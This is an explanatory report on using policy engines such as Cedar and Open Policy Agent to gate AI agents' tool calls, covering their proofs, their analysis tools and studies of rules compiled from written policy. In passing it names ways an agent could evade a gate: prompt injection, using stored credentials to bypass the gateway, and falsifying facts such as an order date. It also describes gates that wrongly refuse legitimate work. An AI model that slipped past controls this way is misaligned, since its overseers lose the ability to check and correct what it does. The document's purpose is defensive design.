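# Machine-enforced safety policy for AI deployments and how it fails

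## Policy engines and their move from cloud compliance to AI agents

A policy engine is software that checks a request against machine-readable rules and returns allow or refuse. Cloud companies built these engines for access control and compliance. The engines determine who may change which system, and stop engineers from creating publicly readable storage or servers that nobody owns. Since 2025, companies have also used them to check requests from AI agents, meaning AI models that act by calling tools such as a payment service or a command line. Each tool call is a structured request containing the tool's name and its arguments.

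Suppose a customer-service agent for an online shop may refund up to $200, and larger refunds need a manager's approval. The agent proposes a refund of $150, the policy engine returns "allow", and the payment service sends the money. This shows at least that the engine compared the request with some rules and found one that permits it. The engine can check whether the shop owed the refund, or whether somebody tricked the agent into proposing it, only as far as somebody has turned those questions into rules and supplied the data.

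### From ticket queues to code

Compliance rules began as documents that people enforced by hand. *Why Policy as Code*, by the infrastructure software company HashiCorp, describes the old routine. Somebody translated the business's requirements into a Word document, engineers filed a ticket for each change, and a compliance or security team checked the ticket against the document before approving or denying it. This was slow and error-prone, and it got worse as companies automated everything around it. Policy-as-code keeps the rules as versioned, testable text that a policy engine can run. HashiCorp announced its own policy language, Sentinel, in 2017. One sample rule confines production systems to one cloud region and test systems to another, and whoever writes such a rule can test it on made-up cases before it affects real systems. HashiCorp also wanted the check to run before a change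 takes effect, because somebody has to repair any violation found afterwards.

The architecture is older than the cloud products. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) describes it for routers that reserve network capacity for particular traffic and need some way to decide whose reservations to accept. A policy enforcement point in the router receives each request, adds the information that the rules need and sends everything to a policy decision point, which may run on a separate server. The decision point applies the rules, checking a directory or billing database if necessary, and returns an answer that the enforcement point must carry out. The enforcement point has to consult the decision point even when a request carries no policy information, so nobody can escape the rules by leaving that information out.

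Today's products keep this split. The policy engine is the decision point, and a gate holds a request until the engine returns a decision.

### One cloud rule, step by step

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine with its own rule language, Rego. The "agent" in its name does not refer to an AI agent. A program that needs a decision sends OPA structured data, OPA evaluates it using its rules and any background data it holds, and the program acts on the result. A fact is any piece of data that a rule reads, such as the user's role or the amount of a refund, whether the program sends it or OPA already holds it.

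The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a nonprofit that hosts much of the open-source software behind cloud services, accepted OPA as an early-stage project in April 2018 and gave it "graduated" status, which marks a project as mature, in February 2021. By then Goldman Sachs, Netflix, Pinterest and T-Mobile ran it in production, according to CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Open Policy Agent Graduation* (2021). The same announcement cites a survey of more than 150 organisations in which 91% used OPA at some stage between quality testing and production. The respondents were already OPA users, so the figure shows how far they had got in deploying it but is little evidence of how many companies use policy engines.

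One of the most common uses of policy engines was admission control in Kubernetes, the open-source system that runs packaged programs across large groups of machines. According to the Kubernetes documentation, an admission controller intercepts a request to create, change or delete something after the system has checked the sender's identity and permissions but before it stores the result. The request fails if any controller rejects it. Requests to read data bypass this layer, so a company that wants to restrict who can see data needs a different control.

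A common rule at this gate requires everything to have an owner. *Required Labels*, from Open Policy Agent (OPA), applies it to namespaces, the compartments into which Kubernetes divides a system. When an engineer asks for a new namespace, the gate holds the request and passes its contents to the engine, which subtracts the labels on the request from those the rule requires. If any remain, the engine returns a refusal that names the missing label. A second test compares the label's value with a pattern. In the sample, the owner `user.agilebank.demo` passes, while plain `user` fails, as does a namespace with no label. OPA can log each evaluation for auditors to read later.

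The owner label is a required field, meaning a fact that somebody must supply before a request can pass. Purposes and ticket numbers are often required too. The sample rule checks that the name has the right form, but it cannot check that the person named looks after the namespace or still works at the organization.

Operators also have to decide what happens when the check itself breaks. A check is fail-open if it lets requests pass while it is broken and fail-closed if it blocks them. Kubernetes offers a controller that queries an outside service about whether a software image may run, and one setting determines whether images are allowed when that service does not answer. The documentation's sample configuration uses `defaultAllow: true`, which is fail-open, so an operator who copies it will let images run unchecked during an outage.

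### Why a prompt is not a gate

The shop could write its refund limit into the agent's prompt, and the agent would usually comply. But the model would receive the limit in the same form as everything else it reads, including the customer's email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in material the agent has to process, a technique known as prompt injection. Better training makes the attack fail more often, but it does not guarantee that the limit is checked every time.

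In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises customers to treat the language model as untrusted and to put enforcement outside it. The model cannot move money by itself. It produces text that proposes a tool call, and ordinary software then makes the call, so a gate at that point works regardless of the model's reasoning.

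AWS considers three alternatives and finds problems with each. A fixed workflow removes the uncertainty, but also most of the reason for using an agent. Checks inside each tool's code are more robust than prompts, but they are scattered over many services and nobody can audit them together. Having a person confirm every step removes the agent's autonomy and invites approval fatigue, in which people scrutinise requests less as they repeat. AWS sells the product that this reasoning favours, but the reasoning is sound, with one condition. As AWS itself states, enforcement covers only the tool traffic that goes through the gateway. If an agent can reach the payment service by another route, its calls on that route are not checked.

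### The products

Amazon's version is Policy in AgentCore, part of its service for running agents. AWS previewed it on 2 December 2025 and made it generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts each tool call, and the policy engine evaluates it. The rules are in Cedar, an open-source authorisation language developed by AWS. Cedar leaves out loops and stored state, which keeps evaluation fast and lets software prove properties of a set of rules. Customers can write Cedar themselves or describe a rule in English for a language model to draft in Cedar. Automated checks then test the draft.

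When an agent asks which tools exist, the gateway can also leave out those that the rules would always block. An agent that has never seen a deletion tool is less likely to attempt a deletion.

Plain Cedar evaluates one request at a time. In June 2026 AWS let the product's rules also use the results of its content filters, which screen for harmful material and exposed personal data, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). That summer it released Dogwood, a language that accepts every Cedar rule and adds conditions on what the agent did earlier. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's analysis tools do not work on the new conditions, and AWS gave this as its reason for building a separate language.

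OPA also moved to AI agents, through the toolkits programmers use to build them. AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* documents a package that checks Rego rules before every tool call. The rules can allow the call, refuse it, or pause it until a person approves. A call that no rule matches goes ahead unless the programmer adds a line to turn on default deny, which refuses any call that no rule permits. Cedar has default deny built in, so forgetting to write a rule for a tool blocks it in AgentCore but, without that added line, leaves it open in an AI SDK agent. If the engine crashes or cannot be reached, the AI SDK package fails closed, meaning it refuses the call.

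The AI SDK documentation says that a new policy almost always refuses things its author did not mean to refuse, and advises programmers to run it first in a "shadow mode" that logs decisions without enforcing them. This lets them measure precision, the share of a gate's refusals or alerts that are justified. The same page recommends the engine for exact comparisons on structured fields (scopes, thresholds, lists, running totals) and warns against relying on it to recognise toxic language. Such judgements call for a classifier or a model judge (a language model that decides whether an action fits a policy written in ordinary language).

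Microsoft (2026) published a governance toolkit in April. Its engine intercepts each agent action before execution and accepts rules written in Rego, Cedar or the configuration format YAML. Microsoft reports that 99% of checks take less than a tenth of a millisecond. If that holds in ordinary use, the delay is too small to justify leaving the checks out. In June Microsoft added an open specification that defines where in an agent's work the checks happen and what data they receive, because languages like Rego don't define either.

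### Action gates and release gates

All of these products provide action gates, which check an agent's tool calls before they run. A release gate is a check that a model or agent must pass before deployment. Kubernetes' check on software images closely resembles a release gate, because it also runs when somebody wants to deploy a new version.

A company needs both a release gate and an action gate because they check different evidence. For the refund agent, a release gate might require a named owner, a security review and a passing score on a set of simulated customers. It runs once per version and uses only evidence from before the launch. The action gate runs on every refund and checks the actual amount, but it treats a $150 request the same whether the agent was tested well or badly.

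### The refund rule

In Cedar, as AgentCore uses it, the shop's limit comes to a few lines:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
  context.input.amount <= 200
};
```

`permit` is the effect. The other possible effect is `forbid`, and a forbid that matches a request overrides every permit.

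The `principal` line accepts any caller who has signed in with an OAuth identity token. The rule could instead require a particular username or role, since a token can carry either and the agent's model cannot alter the token's contents.

The `action` line names a single tool. Permission to issue refunds does not extend to a neighbouring tool that hands out store credit.

The `resource` line names the gateway that the call passes through, and a working rule gives its full Amazon address there. In a cloud storage rule, the resource would be the thing at risk, such as a folder of customer records. Here the customer's order and account are not the resource, so they have to be supplied as facts if they matter.

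The `when` block holds the condition. `context.input` contains the arguments of the tool call, so `amount` is the figure that the agent wrote. It has to be a whole number for this comparison to work. AWS's *Schema constraints* shows that if a tool declares its amounts as general numbers, the rule receives decimals, for which Cedar has a separate comparison. The rule uses `<=` because "up to $200" includes $200. In an example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the requirement is $500 or less but the rule tests for less than $500, so a customer who is owed exactly $500 gets nothing. This is a small specification gap, a difference between a rule as written and the requirement it was meant to enforce.

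A $150 refund passes, but a $350 refund matches no permit, so default deny refuses it. The rule doesn't mention the manager, so the shop has no way to approve larger refunds. A second permit could accept larger amounts when the caller's token shows a manager's role, but then anything the agent does in a manager's session counts as approved, whether or not the manager looked at it. Dogwood allows something closer to the policy. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives a rule that permits a sale of shares only if somebody approved a sale of the same number of shares in the same stock within the previous hour, and the shop could tie its approvals to an order and an amount in the same way. With OPA in the AI SDK, the rule would return the third answer, and the agent would wait for a person.

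For the $150 refund, then, the engine confirmed that a signed-in caller used the refund tool through the shop's gateway and that the amount was at most $200. It did not check why the customer wanted the money or whether the agent had already paid a refund on the same order ten minutes earlier.

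## How the engine decides and what has been proved about it

So far the shop has one `permit`. A working set of rules contains many permits and forbids, often written by different people, and several may apply to the same refund. Cedar combines them by a fixed procedure. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) give it in four lines of pseudocode in *Cedar*.

### The decision procedure

The engine first sets aside rules that name a different principal or resource from the one in the request, which saves time when there are many rules. It then joins each remaining rule's conditions on principal, action and resource with the condition in its `when` block, forming a single expression that is either true or false for the request. A rule can also have an `unless` block, whose condition must be false. The engine allows the request if at least one permit rule is true and no forbid rule is true.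 Otherwise it refuses.

Default deny and the priority of forbids both follow from that test. The order of the rules makes no difference, because the test depends only on whether a true permit or a true forbid exists. Cedar has no general loops, so evaluation always ends. A rule cannot read a file, use the network or influence another rule. The same rules, request and facts therefore always produce the same decision. The current time is one of the facts, so a rule with a deadline can allow a refund on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday.

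Suppose the shop now decides that nobody gets a refund on an order more than 90 days old. AWS uses almost the same rule as an example:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
  context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d"))
    < context.system.now
};
```

With this rule beside the $200 permit, three requests come out as follows.

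| Refund requested | Permit (at most $200) | Forbid (over 90 days) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150, order 10 days old | true | false | allow |
| $350, order 10 days old | false | false | refuse |
| $150, order 120 days old | true | true | refuse |

The shop could allow the $350 refund by adding a permit for managers, but no permit can allow a refund on the 120-day-old order, because the forbid overrides all permits. Cedar returns each decision with the names of the rules that determined it, so an engineer reading the log can tell a prohibited refund from one that no rule permitted.

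### When a rule raises an error

Suppose the agent requests a $150 refund but leaves out the order date. Evaluating the forbid rule raises an error because the rule reads that missing field. Cedar skips the rule, the permit rule is still satisfied, and the refund goes through.

Cedar's developers chose to have the engine skip any policy that raises an error. According to a comment in the source code, the decision is made "as if the erroring policy did not exist", and the team debated other ways of handling errors. A test in the same file combines a permit for everything with a forbid that reads a missing field, and the expected result is "Allow". Skipping a broken permit is harmless for safety because it can only lead to more refusals, but skipping a broken forbid removes a protection. An engine that refuses by default can therefore still allow a request that the broken forbid was meant to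 block.

The main defence is the validator, a program that checks rules against a schema, a description of the fields and types that requests may contain. According to Cedar's security documentation, the validator catches misspelled names, comparisons between mismatched types and rules that read an optional field without checking that it is present. AgentCore generates the schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools. If the refund tool lists the order date as optional, the validator rejects the 90-day rule until its author adds the check. If the tool lists the date as required, the rule passes, but the validator's assurance applies only to requests that include a date, so something else must reject requests without one.

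The author can also write the rule so that a missing date leads to a refusal. One way is to move the age limit into the permit, where an error removes the permission. But then every refund permit needs the same condition, including any added later, whereas one forbid covers them all. A safer forbid would apply unless the request has an order date and that date is recent.

### Rego's extra freedom

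OPA's language, Rego, has no built-in notion of permit or forbid. Its users define what counts as a decision and which rule wins, which lets the AI SDK package offer "pause for a person" as a third answer. Rego also allows more elaborate searches through data. Cutler and colleagues point out that readers have to work out how each author chose to combine the rules, and that the worst case takes exponential time, although typical rules run quickly.

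The more important drawback is that Rego policies are hard to analyze. Rego builds on a logic language called Datalog, and no algorithm can determine, for every pair of Datalog programs, whether they always give the same answers. An engineer who changes a Rego rule can test it on sample requests, but can't count on being able to prove that nothing else changed.

Cutler and colleagues also found that Cedar's median decision was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego's on three sample applications, for sharing documents, hosting code and keeping to-do lists. These examples favour Cedar because their rules follow chains of group membership, for which Cedar has a built-in operator and Rego does not. In the document example, at the largest size tested, Rego took 676 millionths of a second and Cedar took five. Both times are negligible next to the time a language model needs to write a tool call, so the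 main reason to use Cedar for an agent is that its policies can be analysed. NVIDIA seems to have reasoned this way. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives decidable comparison of policies as a reason for adopting Cedar in OpenShell, the company's software for confining agents to a restricted environment.

### Proofs and tests of the engine

To check that Cedar does what it is supposed to do, AWS wrote the core of the engine twice (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, *How We Built Cedar*, 2024). One version is a compact model in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The other is the production code, which is written in the language Rust and is about nine times as long.

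The team proved seven properties of the Lean model:

- If any forbid is true, the engine refuses.
- If no permit is true, the engine refuses.
- If the engine allows a request, some permit was true.
- Reordering or duplicating rules does not change the decision.
- Setting aside irrelevant rules does not change it either.
- A rule that passes the validator never raises a type error.
- Every function finishes.

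These proofs do not cover the Rust code that customers run. Every day, the team runs millions of random combinations of rules, data and requests through both the Lean model and the Rust code and looks for disagreements. By 2024, these comparisons and random tests of parts that have no Lean model had found 21 bugs, and work on the proofs had found four more. One disagreement came from an outside software package that accepted a form of internet address the model rejected. The team eventually replaced the package with its own code.

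Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that random testing missed, all since fixed. The most worrying was a mistake in the production version of `in`, the operator that tests whether a user belongs to a group. A rule that lets managers approve larger refunds would depend on that operator, but the generator had never produced an input that triggered the fault. The team fixed it before releasing Cedar as open source. Another bug made the validator run forever on certain inputs, and it was found only when somebody tried to prove that the validator always finished. The parser, which turns the text of a rule into a structure that the engine can evaluate, had no Lean model.

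Still, few programs that companies rely on for access control have had this much scrutiny. Many of the known bugs were in peripheral features, such as comment formatting, that don't affect refunds. The engine may have an undiscovered bug, but that is probably one of the less likely ways for the shop to lose money.

### Comparing rules with a solver

A correct engine will faithfully apply a bad rule. Cedar's analysis tools can find some bad rules before they take effect, by treating a set of rules as the set of all requests it allows. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, write this set as sem(*P*) for rules *P*. Several useful questions then become questions about sets:

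- **Inclusion**, sem(*P*) ⊆ sem(*Q*): does *Q* allow everything that *P* allows?
- **Equivalence**, sem(*P*) = sem(*Q*): do both allow exactly the same requests?
- **Contradiction**, sem(*P*) = ∅: do the conditions in *P* rule each other out, so that it allows nothing?

To answer them, Cedar translates the rules into a logical formula in which the facts are unknowns. It passes the formula to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. If an engineer changes the shop's condition from `<= 200` to `< 200`, the tool asks for an amount *a* that the old rule allows and the new one refuses:

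*a* ≤ 200 and not (*a* < 200)

The only solution is *a* = 200, so the counterexample is a signed-in caller asking through the shop's gateway for a refund of exactly $200. Both versions would have passed a test suite with only a $150 refund and a $350 refund. The tool then checks the reverse, whether any amount satisfies *a* < 200 and not (*a* ≤ 200). None does, which proves that the new rule allows nothing the old one refused.

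AWS gives a case that is harder to spot by eye. An agent may grant bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. Someone then edits the exception so that it applies only if the order also exceeds 200 items. This narrows the exception and so widens the permission, although the added condition looks like a tightening. The new rules grant a discount on an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rules refused. The tool labels the new rules "more permissive".

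The same method finds rules that can never have any effect. One of AWS's examples permits refunds to customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum, because the author typed "and" instead of "or". In another, a permit covers refunds under $100 for Gold customers, but a forbid blocks all refunds under $500 for them. AgentCore runs these checks when somebody attaches rules to a gateway, and rejects the change if it finds such an error. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) ran similar checks on eight sample applications published by Cedar's developers and found possible mistakes in three, all of them rules that were redundant or overshadowed by another rule. Each query took less than a tenth of a second, fast enough to run on every edit.

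These answers depend on a correct translation into logic. In 2024 Cutler and colleagues gave a pen-and-paper proof that the translation is correct. Torlak has since proved in Lean that five entire analyses are sound and complete. Soundness means that when the tool reports that a property holds, no request violates it. Completeness means that when the tool reports a violation, it can produce a real request as evidence. Completeness was hard to prove because the solver considers infinitely many possible users and groups and may return data that could not exist, such as a group that contains itself. SymCert converts the solver's answer into a finite set of data that could exist.

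The proofs assume that the solver has no bugs and that every user or group the rules mention exists in the data. They don't cover AWS's production version of the analysis, which is again a Rust program that the company tests daily against the Lean original.

Cedar also cannot analyse all of the shop's own policy. If the shop uses a Dogwood condition to require a manager's earlier approval, the solver can check the $200 limit but not the approval.

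### Four conditions for the guarantee

Let *F* be the set of actions that the shop needs to prevent, such as refunds above $200 that no manager approved. The gate prevents every action in *F* if four conditions hold:

- **The engine is correct.** It allows a request only if the request belongs to sem(*P*).
- **Every such action passes the gate.** No refund reaches the payment service without the engine's permission.
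- **The facts are true.** The request and the background data describe the refund as it really is.
- **The rule matches what its authors meant.** No action in *F*, truthfully described, belongs to sem(*P*).

Suppose a refund in *F* goes out. It passed the gate, so the engine allowed it, and a correct engine allows only requests in sem(*P*). Since the facts were true, sem(*P*) contains a truthful description of a forbidden refund, which contradicts the condition on the rule.

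If any one of the conditions fails, the shop can pay out money it did not intend to. A bug in the `in` operator could make the engine treat a clerk as a manager. An agent that holds the payment service's password could bypass the gate and send a refund from the command line. An agent could also supply a recent date for an old order. The rule could cap each payment when the shop meant to cap the total for each order.

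Some facts are easier to falsify than others. The payment service pays the amount in the tool call, so an agent that understates the amount only sends less money. The order date does not affect the amount paid, so an agent that writes the date can falsify it without reducing the payment. AWS draws a related distinction between the customer's tier, which comes from the identity token, and the order quantity, which comes from the model.

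The Lean proofs and the random tests support the engine's correctness. The solver can help check that the rules mean what the shop intended, provided that somebody writes the requirement a second time in formal language. For example, the shop could state separately that no refund may exceed $200 without a manager's role, and have the solver prove that its full set of rules, perhaps 60 by then, never violates that limit. This catches slips in the rules but not a misunderstanding repeated in the separate requirement.

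Vatsa and colleagues describe such a misunderstanding in a system that drafts Cedar rules and proves them against a reviewed target. A musician wants to let her band members download her new album. If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", members of any band can download it. Every later check uses the same vocabulary, so none can detect the error. A reviewer has to notice it in the schema.

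The proofs about Cedar do not establish whether the agent has another route to the payment service or whether the order date is correct. According to Cedar's security documentation, its developers are responsible for making sure Cedar evaluates rules correctly, and users are responsible for writing the right rules, establishing who is calling and keeping attackers away from the data.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) argues that "determinism is not the same as correctness". Its gate uses a different logic language and also gives the same answer every time. It was tested on whether to admit each of 16 tools, half of them with hidden malicious behaviour. With the best combination of evidence it was right about 88% of them, and it would make the same mistakes on every run. On 20 scenarios in which an agent was already at work, the gate made no errors with its full set of rules.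 A version written in ordinary code, with the rules about combinations of actions removed, wrongly allowed four scenarios given the same facts. The numbers are small, and the paper calls for scenarios written by other people. But the four errors came from missing rules, so a proof that the engine evaluates rules correctly would not have prevented them.

Vendors tend to leave out the conditions. In December 2026 AWS launched Greenlight, which applies automated reasoning to block tool calls that violate a company's policies (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) describes the product as providing "mathematical certainty". At the launch, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps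 correctly. This is roughly right if errors are independent and any one of them spoils the task. However, a gate can stop only errors that break a rule, and refunding $150 to a customer who was owed nothing does not break one.

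## Errors made in turning written policy into rules

A company that puts a gate in front of an agent often already has a policy written in ordinary language for its employees, and somebody has to turn it into rules the engine can run. To turn the shop's sentence "Refunds over $200 need a manager's approval" into a rule, the rule writer has to decide which tools it covers, what counts as approval and which fact shows that the manager gave it.

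Language models now do much of the translation from written policy into rules, in AgentCore and in a growing number of research systems. Several research groups have measured how often these rules are wrong and what kinds of errors they contain.

### How a sentence becomes a rule

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a policy document into rules for an action gate. The paper tests it on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telecom company and has to follow the company's written policy.

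A NOMOS rule lists the tools it guards, gives one condition and records the policy sentence it came from. A prohibition blocks a call while its condition is true, and a precondition blocks a call until its condition is true. If the fact needed to check the condition is missing, a prohibition lets the call through, as Cedar's forbid on old orders did when the order date was absent. A precondition blocks the call in that case, so the compiler defaults to preconditions for approvals and confirmations.

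The compiler works in four passes:

1. Ordinary code splits the document into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It has to choose a condition from a fixed list and can only express it as "block when" the condition holds. Code then works out whether that makes a prohibition or a precondition. In an earlier version the model wrote rules freely, and on one policy it turned some of them around, so that they blocked the permitted case.
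3. Code checks each proposal against the descriptions of the agent's tools, and repairs or rejects those that cannot work. The model makes its proposals five times over, and a rule needs a majority to survive.
4. Code writes out the surviving rules with a report of every repair and rejection.

People still do part of the translation. They have to write the list of conditions, 34 for the three companies, and the code that evaluates each one. The list has two accompanying tables, one giving the arguments each condition reads and the other giving the tools that can satisfy it. For example, a login tool can satisfy "the user has logged in".

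For example, the airline's policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". The model proposed blocking the tool that updates a reservation's flights when the cabin is basic economy. The condition was on the list, the tool existed, and the tool took the reservation number the condition needed, so the rule passed every check and went into the gate. The rule was wrong because it also blocked cabin changes, which use the same tool and which the policy allows for basic economy passengers.

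### Rules that cannot work

The model made 79 proposals from the airline policy, 29 of which named real tools but could not work properly as written. The same was true of 7 of the 53 proposals it made from the retail policy.

| Defect in the proposed rule | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
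| Reads an argument that the tool does not take | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Covers all tools, with no way to narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

These totals include repeats because the model went through each policy five times. After merging duplicates and dropping proposals without a majority, the compiler kept ten airline rules and five retail rules. The percentages therefore measure how often a proposal fails, and the number of distinct mistakes is smaller.

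The worst retail defect came from a harmless instruction to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in. The blocked tools included the two that look up a customer by email address or by name and postcode. Those lookups are the only way to log a customer in, so no conversation could get past its first step.

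A human reader would assume that "before doing anything else" makes an exception for logging in, but the compiler needs an explicit check to avoid blocking the tools used to log in. Let *T* be the tools that a rule guards and *E* the tools that can satisfy its condition. The compiler removes *E* from *T*, so the rule guards only *T* \ *E*. For the login rule, this unblocks the two lookup tools and leaves the rest guarded. The shop could make the same mistake by blocking every tool until a manager approves, including the one that sends the manager a request.

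The compiler also rejects a rule if its condition requires *E* to contain something but none of *E*'s tools exist in this deployment, because the condition can never become true. If a condition reads an order number and a tool takes no order number, the compiler removes that tool from the rule. None of these checks requires a solver or a second language model.

The problem persisted with a larger model. When Yu and colleagues had a frontier model translate the airline policy, six of its 91 proposed rules referred to arguments that the tools did not take. Another required a login before any of the airline's 14 tools could run, although the airline agent had no login tool. That rule would have refused every call, but the gate discarded it when loading the file.

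To test how much the checks helped, Yu and colleagues froze a new set of proposals and compiled it with every check turned off. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could never work.

Repairs can also change what a rule means. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, one rule for the messaging service Slack checked a "recipient" argument that the tool did not have, so the rule never fired. The compiler substituted a broader condition, covering any target the user had not named. The new condition stopped the attacks that had been getting through, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57% to 14%.

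The checks also examine each rule separately. If one rule requires a login before an order lookup and another requires an order lookup before a login, each rule passes, but together they prevent anyone from doing either. Yu and colleagues wrote a two-rule file with this kind of fault, and it loaded without an error. Cedar's solver would probably miss the fault too, because each rule allows some requests and the conflict is in the sequence of calls.

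### Replaying old conversations

Some rules pass every structural check but contradict the policy. The telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced a rule that forbids payment requests when a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passes because the tool exists and the arguments match.

Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations. They took recordings of an agent working without a gate, kept those the benchmark scored as successes, then ran each recorded tool call through the new rules and counted the refusals. A rule is suspect if it would have blocked a call in a successful run.

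The telecom rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations. About half of successful conversations included such a request, so the rule would have disrupted much of the agent's useful work. The same condition also guarded the tool that restores a suspended phone line. It refused none of the 44 calls to that tool, and it made sense there because a customer with an overdue bill should not get the line back. Deleting the whole rule would have removed this protection, so the replay reports a refusal rate for each combination of rule and tool.

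Replaying takes little compute because the gate needs no language model, and one run per history is enough because the gate always returns the same result for the same history. Replaying does need recordings, so a shop whose agent has never issued a refund would have to simulate some. After a refusal, a live agent would depart from the recording, so a replay does not show how many tasks would fail.

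The threshold is a weak point. Yu and colleagues flag a combination when it refuses at least 90% of calls, and they chose 90% over 100% because the telecom rule had let two calls through. They therefore used the same case to set the threshold and to demonstrate the method. The replay flagged nothing on the airline and retail policies, yet one airline rule would have refused five of the six bookings in successful conversations. That rule required a new "yes" from the customer for every change, and the agent often made several changes on a single "yes".

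Whether those refusals were mistakes depends on what the policy means by confirmation. If each change needs its own confirmation, the airline agent broke the policy in 66% of the changes it made without a gate. If one "yes" can cover a list of changes the agent has announced, it broke the policy in 37%. Yu and colleagues say the policy's wording supports the stricter reading, but the company might not have considered the question until somebody had to write the rule.

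Replaying successful recordings also finds only rules that block too much. It cannot detect a missing rule, which blocks nothing. The compiler generated proposed rules from eight of the retail policy's 12 sections, and its final rules did not restrict where a refund could go. An agent could therefore send the money to a card that the customer had not used for the purchase.

### When a high refusal rate looks like success

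In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) also replayed recordings, but counted refusals as evidence that their rules worked. Their pipeline writes Cedar rules for an agent that handles medical records. One language model drafts the rules, Cedar's tools check for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect, and another model judges whether the draft fits the original text.

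The recordings came from MedAgentBench, a test of how well agents use electronic medical records. MedAgentBench has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had earlier written an 88-rule policy with a language model's help and programmed 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues gave all 88 rules to their pipeline. To make the comparison fair, they also had a model copy further restrictions from Hong and colleagues' software.

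The resulting gate refused something in 30% to 58% of the runs on ordinary tasks, depending on the tools the agent had. In many runs the agent only looked things up, so Mondl and colleagues also counted the runs in which it tried to write to a record:

| Tools in the recorded runs | Ordinary tasks refused | Adversarial tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain web requests | 89 of 89 | 34 of 34 |
| A separate tool for each operation | 79 of 84 | 33 of 33 |
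| The same tools with the 23 hand-written rules | 85 of 86 | 32 of 32 |

The adversarial tasks are designed to manipulate the agent into breaking the policy, so a high refusal rate is desirable there. But on the ordinary tasks, the gate still refused something in 94% to 100% of the runs with a write. Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rates to their rules enforcing parts of the policy that the 23 hand-written rules leave out.

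That may be partly right, since an agent held to 88 rules that the benchmark's designers never wrote could easily break one whenever it changes a record. But a gate that refused every write without checking it would score 100% in all six cells, so readers cannot tell from the table whether a gate is thorough or makes the agent useless. Mondl and colleagues state that they measured coverage, not usefulness, and warn that developers switch off protections that are too strict.

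The counts for individual rules are somewhat suspicious. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before a write. If the recorded tasks gave the agent one instruction and nobody to answer its questions, no write could satisfy the confirmation rule. Yu and colleagues had this problem with AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their first policy required a separate confirmation, but the tasks had no place for one, so they rewrote the clause.

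To measure the gate's precision, someone would have to check a sample of the refused writes and count how many broke the policy. Running the agent with the gate in place would show how many patients' records the agent could still update correctly.

### Translating the rule back

Another way to check a rule is to translate it back into English. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for FORGE, a gate whose rules are written in Datalog, the logic language Rego builds on. The translation pipeline first breaks the policy into numbered requirements and checks that every requirement has at least one rule and every rule belongs to a requirement. A language model then describes each rule in English without seeing the requirement, because it might otherwise read the requirement's meaning into the rule. Finally, the pipeline compares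 the description with the original requirement.

If someone had written the shop's limit as `< 200`, the model would describe it as "refunds under $200 are allowed", which does not match "up to $200".

The pipeline also tests the rules on recorded conversations. A language model reads the policy and labels each tool call as permitted or not, and the pipeline revises the rules until they match the labels or somebody decides that a label is wrong. Palumbo and colleagues translated τ²-bench's airline policy five times, using recordings of ten tasks, then tried each translation on three other tasks with five attempts per task. All five translations had matched the labels on every recorded decision, but only two succeeded in all 15 attempts on the new tasks, as the hand-written rules did. The other three succeeded in 14, 13 and 10.

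Seven of the eight failures involved a customer who was entitled to cancel a flight. The airline allows a cancellation if any one of several conditions holds:

*business class* or *booked within 24 hours* or *cancelled by the airline* or (*insured* and *covered reason*)

The main fault in the translations was that they required a covered reason, such as illness, for every cancellation, when only customers relying on insurance need one. The rules for recognising a reason also did not match this customer's phrasing. The hand-written policy did not match it either, but it let the customer qualify in another way.

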